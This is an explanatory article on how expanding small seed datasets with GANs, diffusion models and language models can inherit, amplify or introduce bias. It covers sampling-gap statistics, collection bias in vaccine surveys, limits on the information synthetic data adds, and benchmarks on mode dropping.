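# How generative data augmentation amplifies gaps and biases in small seed datasets

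## What it means to expand a small dataset with a generative model

Generative data augmentation enlarges a small set of real examples by adding artificial ones from a generative model. The real examples are called the seed data, or the seed, and the model is called the generator. A hospital with two hundred scans of a rare tumour might generate two thousand more and train a diagnostic program on all of them. Companies that build language models similarly expand a short list of human-written instructions into many thousands.

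Generative augmentation extends an older practice. Engineers have long enlarged image collections by rotating or brightening existing pictures, and tables by interpolating between neighbouring rows, a method called SMOTE. These methods stay close to the original data. A generator can produce a patient or a question that nobody ever recorded, which makes it more useful but also makes its errors harder to spot. *Data Augmentation and Synthetic Data Generation in Rare Disease Research* (Finetti, Roncaglia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 118 studies and found that rotations, brightness changes and similar transformations still accounted for 49.3% of the methods. Deep generative models accounted for 26.1%, and their use has grown quickly since 2021. In the studies that reported sizes, image collections grew about threefold on average.

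Small datasets are often lopsided as well as small. A generator can copy the lopsidedness, make it worse, or add some of its own.

### Why real data run short

Some cases are rare. Finetti and colleagues put the number of rare diseases at about 7,000. Together these diseases affect more than 350 million people, but each has few patients, who wait six years on average for a correct diagnosis. Privacy rules also limit the data hospitals can pool.

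Large datasets can also have too little data on some conditions or groups. The review *Generative AI and Language Models in Human Genetics and Health* notes that disease cohorts hold more information on common conditions and majority populations. A study with thousands of participants may therefore include too few people from a minority group to support any conclusion about them.

In other fields, cases are plentiful but judging them is expensive. Developers of language models pay people to compare answers, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts the price of one comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and delivers over about six weeks. An AI model can make the same comparison for less than a cent.

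### From seed to expanded dataset

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) divides synthetic data production into generation, curation and evaluation. A developer first gathers a seed dataset and conditions a generator on it by training the generator on the seed, adapting an already trained model to it, or placing seed examples in a prompt. The developer then draws samples, checks them, discards the bad ones, mixes the rest with the real data and trains a model on the mixture. A fair test uses held-out real data, which played no part in generation or training.

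In *When Does Synthetic Pose Data Help?*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a pipeline of this kind to make training data for a program that locates people's joints in photographs. Their seed dataset was 1,589 real images from COCO, a public collection. They used a pretrained image generator without changing it, and guided it with a text prompt, a body pose and an outline. They then applied two filters, with thresholds calibrated on real photographs. The first compared each picture with written descriptions of wanted and unwanted content. The second ran a pose detector and rejected pictures in which it found fewer than twelve body points with reasonable confidence. The pose detector also labeled the synthetic pictures, so its mistakes went into the training data, and the team did not audit them.

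They scored each trained model on 280 held-out real images, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Training data | Images | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 1,589 | 0.746 |
| Unfiltered synthetic only | 479 | 0.449 |
| Filtered synthetic only | 518 | 0.430 |
| Real plus unfiltered synthetic | 2,068 | 0.761 |
| Real plus filtered synthetic | 2,107 | 0.753 |

Training on synthetic images alone gave far worse results than training on real ones, though part of the gap may be because the synthetic sets were about a third the size of the real one. The gain from mixing real and synthetic images could be chance, since it is small and each score comes from a single training run. The mixed sets also gave the model more images and more training steps. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only a positive trend. Filtering the synthetic images showed no benefit, but the filtered images came from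 a separate generation run, so the comparison is a weak test of the filter.

The steps are similar for text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Self-Instruct, in which developers show a language model a few human-written instructions and repeatedly prompt it to write new tasks with their inputs and answers.

Some developers repeat the cycle, training each new generator on the previous one's output. This risks model collapse, in which the outputs progressively lose rare cases and then decline in quality. Xie and Hu (2026) survey this problem in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*.

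### Kinds of generator

Every generative model learns an approximation of the distribution behind its training data, then draws new samples from that approximation. The main types differ in how they do this.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. One turns random noise into samples, and the other learns to distinguish those samples from real ones. As both improve, the samples come to resemble the training data. However, GANs are prone to mode dropping, in which they fail to produce some of the distinct clusters of cases in the data.

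A diffusion model learns to reverse each step of a process that gradually adds random noise to real examples. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise little by little, often guided by a text description or a pose.

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and generates text by repeating that step. To expand a dataset, a developer can put a few seed examples in the prompt and ask for more like them, without training the model further. The examples can also be rows of a table written out as text.

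A generator's training data before the seed dataset matters as much as its design. If a hospital trains a GAN from scratch on two hundred scans, those scans are its only training data. Diffusion models and language models are usually pretrained on enormous collections from elsewhere.

### Sampling temperature

A language model does not choose its next token outright. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the pick. If q(x) is the model's probability for token x, then at temperature t the software uses

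q_t(x) = q(x)^(1/t) / Σ_y q(y)^(1/t)

where the sum runs over all tokens y. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower values favour whatever was already likely, and higher values even things out.

Suppose a model generating patient records fills in a field as "urban" with 90% probability and "rural" with 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.7, the share of rural patients falls to about 4%, and at 0.5 it falls to about 1%. At 2, it is 25%. A developer who lowers the temperature to get cleaner records therefore removes most of the rural patients, perhaps without noticing.

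Raising a language model's sampling temperature is not a reliable way to restore the variety its output lacks. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, separate the quality of generated text from its coverage, the proportion of real text that the model can reproduce. In most contexts only a few tokens make sense, but the model gives every token some probability, and a high temperature makes the unsuitable ones more likely. As the temperature rises, coverage commonly increases at first and then drops below where it started. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports an experiment with the language model OLMo in which a temperature of about 1.9 gave the output as much variety as the training data, but more of the output fell outside the range of real continuations.

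### Where a synthetic sample gets its information

Any true information about the world in a synthetic sample comes from either the seed dataset or the generator's prior, which is what a pretrained generator would produce without seeing the seed. Random noise adds variation but no facts, and a filter can only choose among samples the generator has already produced.

In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) count augmentation as a success if a model trained on real and synthetic data makes fewer errors on the population where it will be used than a model trained on real data alone. They argue that a generator trained only on the seed data "cannot add new information" about that population. It may still help a little by smoothing out quirks of individual records, which makes the trained model more stable. But the studies they cite found generative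 augmentation about as good as duplicating or interpolating rare records, or modestly better.

A generator's prior knowledge can also improve the models trained on its output. Kulynych and colleagues describe work by Ktena and others in which diffusion models for medical images learned from outside data, including unlabelled images from the clinics where the diagnostic model would be used. Adding synthetic images for poorly represented groups made diagnosis more consistent across groups and sites. For tables with fewer than a hundred rows, *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) notes that language models' prior knowledge has improved classifiers trained on the expanded data.

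The prior also causes many problems. A developer whose seed contains no rural patients over eighty can prompt a language model to generate some. The developer specifies the missing cases, but the details (their illnesses, their medicines, how they describe pain) all come from the prior. If the model learned little about such people, those details are guesses in a plausible format. Kulynych and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that synthetic members of under-represented groups can be "caricatures".

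### Inheritance, amplification and introduced bias

In a region where 20% of patients live in rural areas, a seed dataset of 200 patient records might include only 20 from rural patients, or 10%. A generative model then expands the seed to 10,000 records.

If 1,000 of those are rural, the share is still 10%, and the synthetic data have inherited the skew of the seed. If only 400 are rural, the share is 4%. This is amplification, because the shortfall against the real population has grown from 10 percentage points to 16. Amplification can also appear a step later, when a model trained on the synthetic data shows a larger skew than the seed did. Bias is introduced if the rural share stays at 10% but nearly all the generated rural patients are over seventy, although the rural patients in the seed were no older than anyone else. That bias was not in the seed, so it must come from the generator,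 a filter or whatever assigned the labels.

*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) argues that bias has meaning only relative to a stated goal or reference, so these labels depend on the reference chosen. If the region had been 10% rural, the seed would have been unbiased, and a generated share of 4% would count as introduced bias. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* measures bias as the distance between the average of some statistic, such as a group's share, in the generated data and its average in a reference distribution. In the example, that distance is 16 points. Distinguishing amplification from inheritance also requires the seed's own distance from the same reference.

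A generator can do harm even when it preserves every percentage in the seed data. If three of the twenty rural patients in the seed happened to share an unusual complication, the generator would give it to about 150 of a thousand synthetic rural patients. An analyst who saw only the expanded table would have no reason to suspect that the pattern arose by chance.

Published work often does not distinguish between these outcomes. *Synthetic data generation*, a review of rare disease research, warns that generation can propagate or even amplify bias in the source data, which are two different results. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, use "bias inheritance" for a different result, in which models pick up and magnify the biases of the language model that wrote their training data. Much of that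 would count here as introduced bias. There is at least a plausible reason to expect amplification in the strict sense, since generators, according to van Duijn and colleagues, tend to over-represent the most common kinds of case and so cut off the rare ones.

### How alignment uses data

Alignment, in the practical sense, means training a language model to behave as its developers and users intend. A pretrained model only continues text. It may respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals.

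Developers usually begin with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers for the model to imitate. They then collect preference data by showing a person two or more responses to the same prompt, called the candidate set, and having them record which is better. This works because people find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. However, the record only compares the responses with each other, so the preferred one may still be wrong.

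Developers can use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that can score any response and learns to score preferred ones higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) also describes a simpler method, direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a reward model.

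People can contribute quite a small share of this data. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 demonstrations, mainly written by people, and comparisons on 33,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used around a million instruction examples, most of them synthetic, and around a million preference pairs. One reason for using so little human data is cost. Another is that preference data work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so existing human judgements become less useful as the model changes.

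AI judges can supply judgements that people have not made. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to revise its own answers and to decide which of two responses is better. People may then contribute as little as a few pages of text to those judgements, and the model's prior determines whatever the principles leave open.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out as a dataset grows, but bias does not, and a cheap AI judge makes it easy to collect a lot of biased data. Lambert expects newcomers to start with AI feedback and larger operations to add human data later, but the mix of human and synthetic data used for the leading models is not public.

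## Finding out what the seed data lacks

Gaps in a seed dataset are easiest to find before a generator adds synthetic records. A table of 10,000 synthetic patients can look complete even if the fifty real records behind it included nobody over eighty. An audit of the seed data first considers gaps caused by chance, because a small random sample misses some groups however carefully researchers collect it.

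### How often a small sample misses a group

Suppose a group makes up a share p of the population and a researcher draws n people at random. Each draw misses the group with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so the probability that all of them miss it is

(1 − p)^n

In a seed of 50 examples, a group that makes up 2% of the population is absent 36% of the time, and a 5% group is absent 8% of the time. Most populations contain many small groups. If ten separate groups each have a 2% share, a seed of 50 will lack between three and four of them on average.

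A group that does appear may still have too few examples to be useful. There is a 74% chance that a 2% group has at most one member among the fifty, and with only one person to learn from, a generator cannot separate what is typical of the group from what is peculiar to that person.

The formula also shows how common an unseen group might be. Setting (1 − p)^50 to 0.05 gives a p of about 5.8%, so a seed of 50 random examples has a one in twenty chance of missing a group that makes up that share of the population. Getting the same risk for a 2% group would take 149 random examples.

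### Estimating what nobody thought to list

That calculation needs a named group with a known share. For everything else there is an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while working on the Enigma cipher. It concerns the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the kinds of case that do not appear in a sample:

missing mass ≈ Φ1 / n

Here Φ1 is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. Suppose a developer sorts 50 real questions to a hospital's chat service by topic, and 12 topics come up exactly once. The estimate is 12/50, so about 24% of future questions will be on topics that the seed lacks.

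This works because any seed question could have been the one collected after the other 49. Twelve of the 50 questions, or 24%, have a topic that none of the others share, so the next question should have about a 24% chance of covering a new topic.

The estimate is rough at this size. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that its expected squared error is approximately

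(1/n) × [2Φ2/n + (Φ1/n)(1 − Φ1/n)]

where Φ2 is the number of kinds that appear twice. In the example this gives a typical error of about 9 percentage points, so the true figure could be below 10% or above 40%. For the least favourable population the typical error at n = 50 is about 11 points. Rajaraman and colleagues also quote an older guarantee that holds for every possible population. At 95% confidence and n = 50 it allows an error of more than 6, which is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

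The estimate assumes independent draws from the population of interest. If five patients had asked ten questions each, their repeated topics could make the seed look more complete than it is. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the topics. More generally, Maghool and Ceravolo point out that the choice of subgroups determines which variation becomes visible.

An estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of everything absent from the seed data, does not show what is missing. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that results on missing mass do not extend to the probability of each unseen kind. A missing 24%, for example, could be a handful of fairly common topics or a thousand rare ones. Even a very low estimate gives little reassurance, since *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains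 that no estimator of the missing mass is consistent for every distribution.

### Sampling gaps and collection bias

The gaps described so far come from sampling, and they shrink as the sample grows. A group that makes up 2% of the population is missing from 36% of random samples of 50, but from only 0.004% of samples of 500.

Collection bias comes from the way people gather the data, and gathering more data the same way does not reduce it. If rural patients cannot reach the clinic that supplies the records, another fifty thousand records from that clinic will leave the same gap. The Good–Turing estimate cannot detect this gap, because it describes only the people who come to the clinic.

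American surveys of COVID-19 vaccination are an unusually well-measured example. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three of them with the official count of first doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC):

| Survey | Typical responses | How it recruited people | Error in mid-May 2021 |
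|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Facebook news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Text message and email | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | Post, to a random sample of addresses | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. In April, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. Because it was so large, its margin of error was tiny even though its estimate was wrong.

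Bradley and colleagues break the error of such a survey into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the number of responses, σ is how much people vary on the quantity being measured, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the dataset includes that person. For 250,000 responses from about 255 million adults, half of them vaccinated, a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of 16 points. The square root shrinks as n grows, but if the recruitment method stays the same, ρ rises enough to offset this, and the error stays the same.

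Surveys in India showed the same pattern. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares a designed survey of about 2,700 with a survey of Facebook users that had a median of 25,000 responses. The designed survey's average error was 14%, much lower than the Facebook survey's 37% but still large.

### Detecting collection bias

The most direct check is to compare the seed with an outside reference such as a census, a disease registry or a log of real use. In the previous section's example, 20 of the 200 patient records in the seed came from rural patients, in a region where 20% of people are rural. A random sample would have about 40, give or take 6, and the chance of getting 20 or fewer is below one in a thousand, so the developer should look for a cause in how the records were collected.

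The reference can be wrong too. Bradley and colleagues repeated their comparison assuming the CDC's figures were off by 5%, and the Facebook survey's error was still between 14 and 20 points. A seed can also match the reference on every recorded attribute and still be biased. The Census Household Pulse had the 14-point error shown above even though it adjusted its results for race and education.

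Records of how the data were gathered can reveal gaps that such a comparison misses. The Household Pulse survey could contact only the roughly 81% of households that had a phone number or email address on file. Axios–Ipsos recruited by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had neither. A developer whose seed data are medical records or user questions can similarly find out who could have entered the dataset, who was invited and who dropped out.

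The third check looks for accidental correlations between the label and an irrelevant attribute. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) scores each recorded attribute on utility, which is how much it reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can infer it from the data alone. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut, which a model can learn instead of the disease.

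An audit of 25,331 skin lesion images, labelled malignant or benign, ranked the year of collection and the image's height and width highest, ahead of age, sex and skin colour. These attributes probably reflect which camera or clinic produced the image. To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark with a similar link to the label, then reversed the link in the test images. The model's score fell by about 0.2 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

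A high score is only a reason to inspect an attribute, since a real symptom would also be informative and easy to detect. A low score does not show that coverage is good. Skin colour had a utility of zero, meaning it did not predict the label in this dataset, but the dataset could still contain very few images of dark skin.

Small seeds limit this kind of audit. In their intensive care data, Drenkow and colleagues merged or dropped categories with fewer than 100 patients, but many seeds have fewer than 100 examples in total. A developer with fifty examples can still tabulate each attribute against the label, but about one unrelated attribute in twenty will appear significant by chance. These chance patterns also matter, because a generator can copy them.

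Preference data can also lack variety in the responses people compare. If the responses in every candidate set share some trait, no number of judgements will show whether people like it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired responses. They found that responses in the PRISM dataset, which came from 21 language models, differed mainly in style, tone and refusals. Content varied more in Community Alignment, where a single model was asked for four answers with diverse values. This check needs no human judgements, so a developer can run it before paying for any.

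Once the judgements exist, the same features can be used to find which kinds of response tend to win. On LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, responses that refused the request won 31 percentage points less often than those that did not, after adjusting for length. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a simple way to filter out chance patterns by splitting the dataset in half and keeping only the effects that have the same direction in both halves. This check is weak by itself because a meaningless effect would pass about half the time.

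### Why more samples add no evidence

Suppose 10 of 50 seed patients, or 20%, have a certain complication. The standard error of that share is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 31%. A developer fits a generator to the 50 records and draws 10,000 more. About 20% of the new patients have the complication too. With 10,050 patients in the formula, the standard error drops to 0.4 points and the interval narrows to between about 19% and 21%.

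Nobody has examined another patient, so the real uncertainty is still at least 5.7 points. The calculated standard error is too small by a factor of about 14.

Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove the general result. They use Fisher information, a measure of how sharply data distinguish between nearby values of an unknown quantity θ. Let X be the seed and S the synthetic sample. The probability of both together is

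p_θ(X) × p(S | X)

Only the first factor depends on θ, because the generator works from the seed and has no other contact with the population. Taking logarithms turns the second factor into a separate term that does not change with θ, so it disappears on differentiation. That leaves

I_{X,S}(θ) = I_X(θ)

Adding a synthetic sample to the seed adds no information about θ. The same is true of the bootstrap, which draws repeatedly from the original observations to measure uncertainty. Even a million bootstrap draws do not make the original estimate more precise.

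The same holds in Bayesian statistics, where an analyst starts with a prior belief and updates it on data. Sampling from the updated belief adds no information.

Prior knowledge is the only other thing synthetic data can contribute. Dale and colleagues give the example of a faulty recorder that drops every second head from a series of coin flips. An analyst who knows about the fault can add the missing heads, but the corrected data will be only as good as that knowledge. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) similarly concludes that augmented data can be more or less faithful than the collected data, depending on how representative the collected data were and whether the assumptions about the population are right.

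A pretrained generator brings in knowledge from data outside the seed, so it may still add information despite the zero result. Dale and colleagues show that it cannot add more information than was in the real data it was trained on. Users rarely know how many relevant cases those data included, or whether some of them are also in the seed. If an analyst counts each synthetic record as a real one, a large number of them can outweigh the seed, and the result then converges on whatever the generator produces.

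Dale and colleagues exclude predictive models from their argument. A training algorithm may make poor use of the information in fifty examples, so synthetic samples can improve its predictions without adding evidence about the population.

### When augmentation can still help

In February 2026, Kulynych and colleagues analyzed prediction and estimation separately. For prediction, much depends on whether the population the seed data came from, P, matches the population the finished model will serve, Q.

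If P and Q are the same, a generator trained only on the seed may help a little through smoothing. If they differ, the generator will reproduce the difference and may enlarge it. Improvement then requires an outside source of information about Q, such as another hospital's records, a pretrained model or expert knowledge of causes.

Even with a good source, the developer needs real cases from Q to check whether augmentation worked. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency, since developers often augment because they lack such cases. A hospital may see better results in its own tests and then sell the model to a second hospital with different patients, where the gain could disappear or reverse. The problem is manageable when a developer has too few real cases for training but enough for testing. Kulynych and colleagues suggest hundreds of cases for testing, compared with thousands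 for training.

In one of their case studies, the work by Ktena and others on medical images, the outside information came from unlabelled images from the target clinics. To confirm the gain in practice, a developer would need labels for images from those clinics, and such labels may not exist.

The other project, by Betker and others, aimed to make image generators follow prompts more closely. Pictures from the web often have short or irrelevant captions, so the team trained a captioning model on carefully chosen, detailed descriptions and used it to rewrite the captions. Image generators trained on the new captions followed prompts substantially better. The outside information came from the captioning model, and the team tested the results on public benchmarks. Because the pictures themselves were real, this success provides little evidence about growing a small seed into a large dataset.

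Estimation is harder because the true value is unknown. A researcher who adds synthetic data to improve an estimate of a drug's average effect cannot check whether the estimate moved closer to the truth. Standard methods also treat synthetic records as real observations, so their confidence intervals may miss the true value too often and their tests may produce false positives.

Kulynych and colleagues apply this to clinical trials that recruit too few patients. El Kababji and others proposed training a generator on the recruited patients and adding synthetic ones to the analysis. They tested the idea with replication studies, but a trial that has actually recruited too few patients has no known result to compare with. The proof by Dale and colleagues supports the same concern, since a generator trained only on the recruited patients adds no evidence about the drug.

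Some methods, such as prediction-powered inference, do give valid results. It combines a small set of measured outcomes with predictions for a larger set of real people whose outcomes are unknown. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of 2,000 unmeasured patients will recover. It also predicted that 58% of 50 measured patients from the same population would recover, but only 50% did. Subtracting this 8-point error from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 52%.

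The confidence interval includes the uncertainty in that correction, which is based on 50 patients. The method therefore helps only if the predictions follow individual outcomes closely. Any gain comes from the 2,000 real patients and from what the model learned elsewhere. Kulynych and colleagues cite work by Poulet and others in which variants of this method improved the statistical power of clinical trials.

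These methods work only for certain quantities, including averages, quantiles and some regressions. Most also require real records with some values missing, and research on guarantees for fully synthetic records has only recently begun.

### Generate, collect or narrow the use

The gaps that the audit finds may need different responses. Generating more examples of a kind of case is reasonable when the aim is prediction, the seed already has varied real examples of that kind, and some real examples remain for testing. It can also be reasonable when the kind is rare in the seed, if there is good reason to think the generator learned about it elsewhere. The test then has to include that kind specifically (see "Testing the expanded dataset as a whole").

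If a kind of case is missing from the seed data, or has only one or two examples, it is usually better to collect more real ones. Random sampling is slow, since it takes about 1,500 people to find 30 members of a 2% group. A developer who knows which group is missing can ask for 30 cases at the places that serve it. Several places are better than one, because a single clinic would add its own collection bias. The developer should also record that the collection was targeted, since the group's share of the seed data will no longer match its share of the population.

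Sometimes nobody can collect the missing cases, because the patients are too few or the law forbids sharing their records. The developer should then narrow the intended use. A diagnostic program built from the records of city adults can be restricted to city adults, with everyone else referred to a doctor. A language model could still write plausible records for the missing patients, but nobody could check them without real cases.

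## Choosing an image or tabular generator that does not drop rare cases

The type of generator affects which rare cases from the seed dataset appear in the generated data. Some types easily drop rare cases, even when every sample they produce looks realistic.

### Why adversarial training drops modes

In a GAN, "generator" means the network that makes the samples. The other network, the discriminator, estimates how likely a sample is to be real. Let p(x) be how often a kind of case x occurs in the training data, and g(x) how often the generator produces it. The best possible discriminator gives x the score

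D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x))

If the generator matched the data perfectly, every score would be 0.5.

Suppose 90% of the patients in the training data are urban and 10% are rural, and the generator produces only urban ones. The discriminator's score D(x) for an urban patient is then 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or 0.47. In the usual form of GAN training, the generator's loss on each sample is −log D(x), so dropping every rural patient raises the loss per sample only from 0.69 to 0.75. A generated patient aged 300 would score 0 because no such patient occurs in the data, and the loss on that sample would have no upper limit.

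A rural patient's record would get the highest possible score, 1, but the generator gets feedback only on samples it produces, and it produces no rural ones. It would have to change its urban records gradually to produce rural ones, and the records in between may look fake.

The general argument uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It has two directions:

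KL(p‖g) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/g(x))

KL(g‖p) = Σ g(x) log(g(x)/p(x))

They penalise opposite errors:

| Generator's error | KL(p‖g) | KL(g‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| Produces no rural patients | infinite | 0.11 |
| Makes a tenth of its patients impossible | 0.11 | infinite |

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that with an ideal discriminator, the usual generator update follows the gradient of KL(g‖p) minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric between p and g, so the KL term determines which errors are penalized more. It penalizes fake-looking samples heavily and missing modes very little.

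This may not be the whole explanation. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that GANs trained to minimise an approximation of KL(p‖g) still produce only a few modes. GANs also often produce fewer modes than their networks have room for, which minimising KL(g‖p) does not explain. The tutorial attributes the problem to the training procedure. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by turning every noise input into the single sample that looks most real. The discriminator then learns to reject that sample, the generator moves to another mode, and this cycle can repeat without the generator ever covering the data. *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks* (2020) proposes another cause, the way training weights individual samples. Since the cause is disputed, a developer should not assume that a GAN with a different cost function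 will keep the rare cases.

### Rare cases lost from faces and census tables

An early study, *Imagining an Engineer* (2018), reported that GANs trained on photographs of engineers reproduced the photographs' skew towards white and masculine faces, and sometimes amplified it. Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, repeated the experiment with 17,245 headshots of engineering professors at American universities. They trained two kinds of GAN, the popular DCGAN and the more advanced ProGAN, and asked crowd workers to label real and generated faces.

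The workers judged 20% of the real faces to have mostly feminine features, but only 6.7% of the DCGAN faces. The share of non-white faces fell from 24% to 1.3% with DCGAN and to 11.3% with ProGAN. These drops are amplification in the strict sense, because Jain and colleagues measured the training data and the output the same way.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the workers saw only 50 real faces and agreed less about which DCGAN faces were feminine or non-white. DCGAN may have generated some of the missing faces too poorly for the workers to recognise them. In a larger check, a commercial face classifier labelled 5,000 images from each source. It classed 16.5% of the real faces as female, compared with 11.8% from DCGAN and 3.9% from AdaGAN, a design meant to reduce mode dropping. ProGAN's share was only 1.7 percentage points below the real one. The losses therefore depended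 heavily on the choice of GAN, and a training set of 17,000 images did not prevent them.

Tabular generators can drop whole categories. Lee, Hajisharif and Johnson (2025), in *The ontological politics of synthetic data*, used several GANs to make synthetic versions of a 1990 table of American adults. The real table included people from 40 countries of origin, but one of the first synthetic versions included only 31. Rare education levels and rare occupations also disappeared.

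Chance can remove a very rare category. If a perfect generator produced a table of the same size, a country with one person in the original would be missing 37% of the time, and a country with five people less than 1% of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for nine lost countries unless nearly all of them had only one or two people. Lee and colleagues blame both mode collapse and software that trims unusual values before generating, but they did not test the two separately.

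The synthetic data contained new combinations of categories and lacked some of the original ones. The original table recorded one person as both a husband and female, and a synthetic version had 259. Widowed women working in technical support appeared in the original but not in the synthetic version. The distributions of single columns, such as age, still looked about right. Lee and colleagues could restore the lost categories by adjusting the GANs, but only because they already knew which ones to look for.

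### Likelihood and diffusion training

A likelihood-based generator is trained to make the training data as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising KL(p‖g). This objective penalises leaving out a real kind of case more heavily than producing things that do not exist. The tutorial illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to data with two separate clusters. Maximum likelihood stretches the curve over both clusters and the empty space between them, while minimising KL(g‖p) puts the curve on one cluster and ignores the other. Variational autoencoders, which compress each example into a short code and learn to rebuild it, approximate likelihood training and are known for blurry pictures.

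Diffusion training also uses every example directly, because the network has to predict the noise added to each real image. It therefore cannot skip the rare images as a GAN's generator can. But a mode that makes up 1% of the images contributes roughly 1% of the total error, so the network can do badly on it and still have a low overall error.

Any of these methods can memorise a very small seed. If the seed contains twenty images, the model that makes them most probable is one that produces only those twenty. A perfect noise predictor for the same images would also turn noise into one of them. Developers avoid this by limiting the network's size, stopping training early, or starting from a pretrained model. According to the tutorial, GANs resist copying because the generator never receives the training data and learns only from the discriminator. This protection may be weak for a tiny seed,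 because a discriminator that has memorised the twenty images will give its best scores to copies of them.

Memorised samples look excellent and keep the seed's proportions, but they add no more variety than duplicates would. A developer can check for them by comparing each generated image with the most similar image in the seed.

### The pet-breed benchmark

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, compared a GAN with a diffusion model on very small seeds. They started with 7,349 photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, then cut three cat breeds to 20 training images each and five more to 50, leaving about 155 for each of the other 29 breeds. They added 500 generated images to each of the eight reduced breeds and trained a classifier to name the breed. The test set contained only real photographs and kept the original balance of breeds.

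The GAN was FastGAN, which is designed for small datasets. The researchers trained it from scratch on one breed at a time. The diffusion model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, pretrained on a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. They adapted it to each breed with LoRA, which trains a small number of extra weights without changing the rest of the model, and prompted it with the breed's name. Of two further conditions, one used ordinary image changes and the other used an equal mix of FastGAN and Stable Diffusion pictures.

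They trained the classifier three times in each condition, with different random seeds (starting numbers for the computer's random choices, which have nothing to do with seed data). The gap is the difference in accuracy between the other breeds and the reduced breeds, with its standard deviation across the three runs:

| Images added | Accuracy, reduced breeds | Accuracy, other breeds | Gap in points |
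|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 93.8% | 12.8 ± 0.5 |
| Flips, rotations, colour changes and blur | 79.1% | 93.9% | 14.8 ± 2.3 |
| FastGAN | 77.8% | 93.3% | 15.4 ± 0.8 |
| Adapted Stable Diffusion | 82.7% | 93.8% | 11.1 ± 1.4 |
| Half FastGAN, half Stable Diffusion | 80.7% | 93.7% | 12.9 ± 0.6 |

FastGAN caused a statistically significant increase in the classifier's bias against the rare breeds (p = 0.013), but the improvement from Stable Diffusion was not significant (p = 0.354). With only three runs, an average change must be about 2.5 times its standard deviation to be significant. The ratio was 5 for FastGAN and 0.7 for Stable Diffusion, so the benchmark gives fair evidence that FastGAN does harm and only a hint that Stable Diffusion helps.

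The three runs also capture only part of the uncertainty, because Gupta and Brown repeated the classifier's training but do not report repeating the whole experiment with a different choice of 20 photographs. Results for single breeds are even less certain. In one run, accuracy on Birman cats fell from 47.5% to 30% with FastGAN, but each breed had only about 40 test photographs, so the drop is a difference of about seven photographs.

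Gupta and Brown attribute the damage to mode collapse. They compared the pictures using the features that the classifier extracts. For the breeds with 20 photographs, the FastGAN pictures formed two or three tight clusters away from the real ones. Their average distance to the nearest real picture was 14.7, compared with 8.9 for Stable Diffusion. The tight clusters fit mode collapse, but a generator that only dropped modes would still draw realistic cats of the remaining kinds, and the FastGAN pictures were blurred and had false colours. Poor image quality may have done as much harm as lack of variety.

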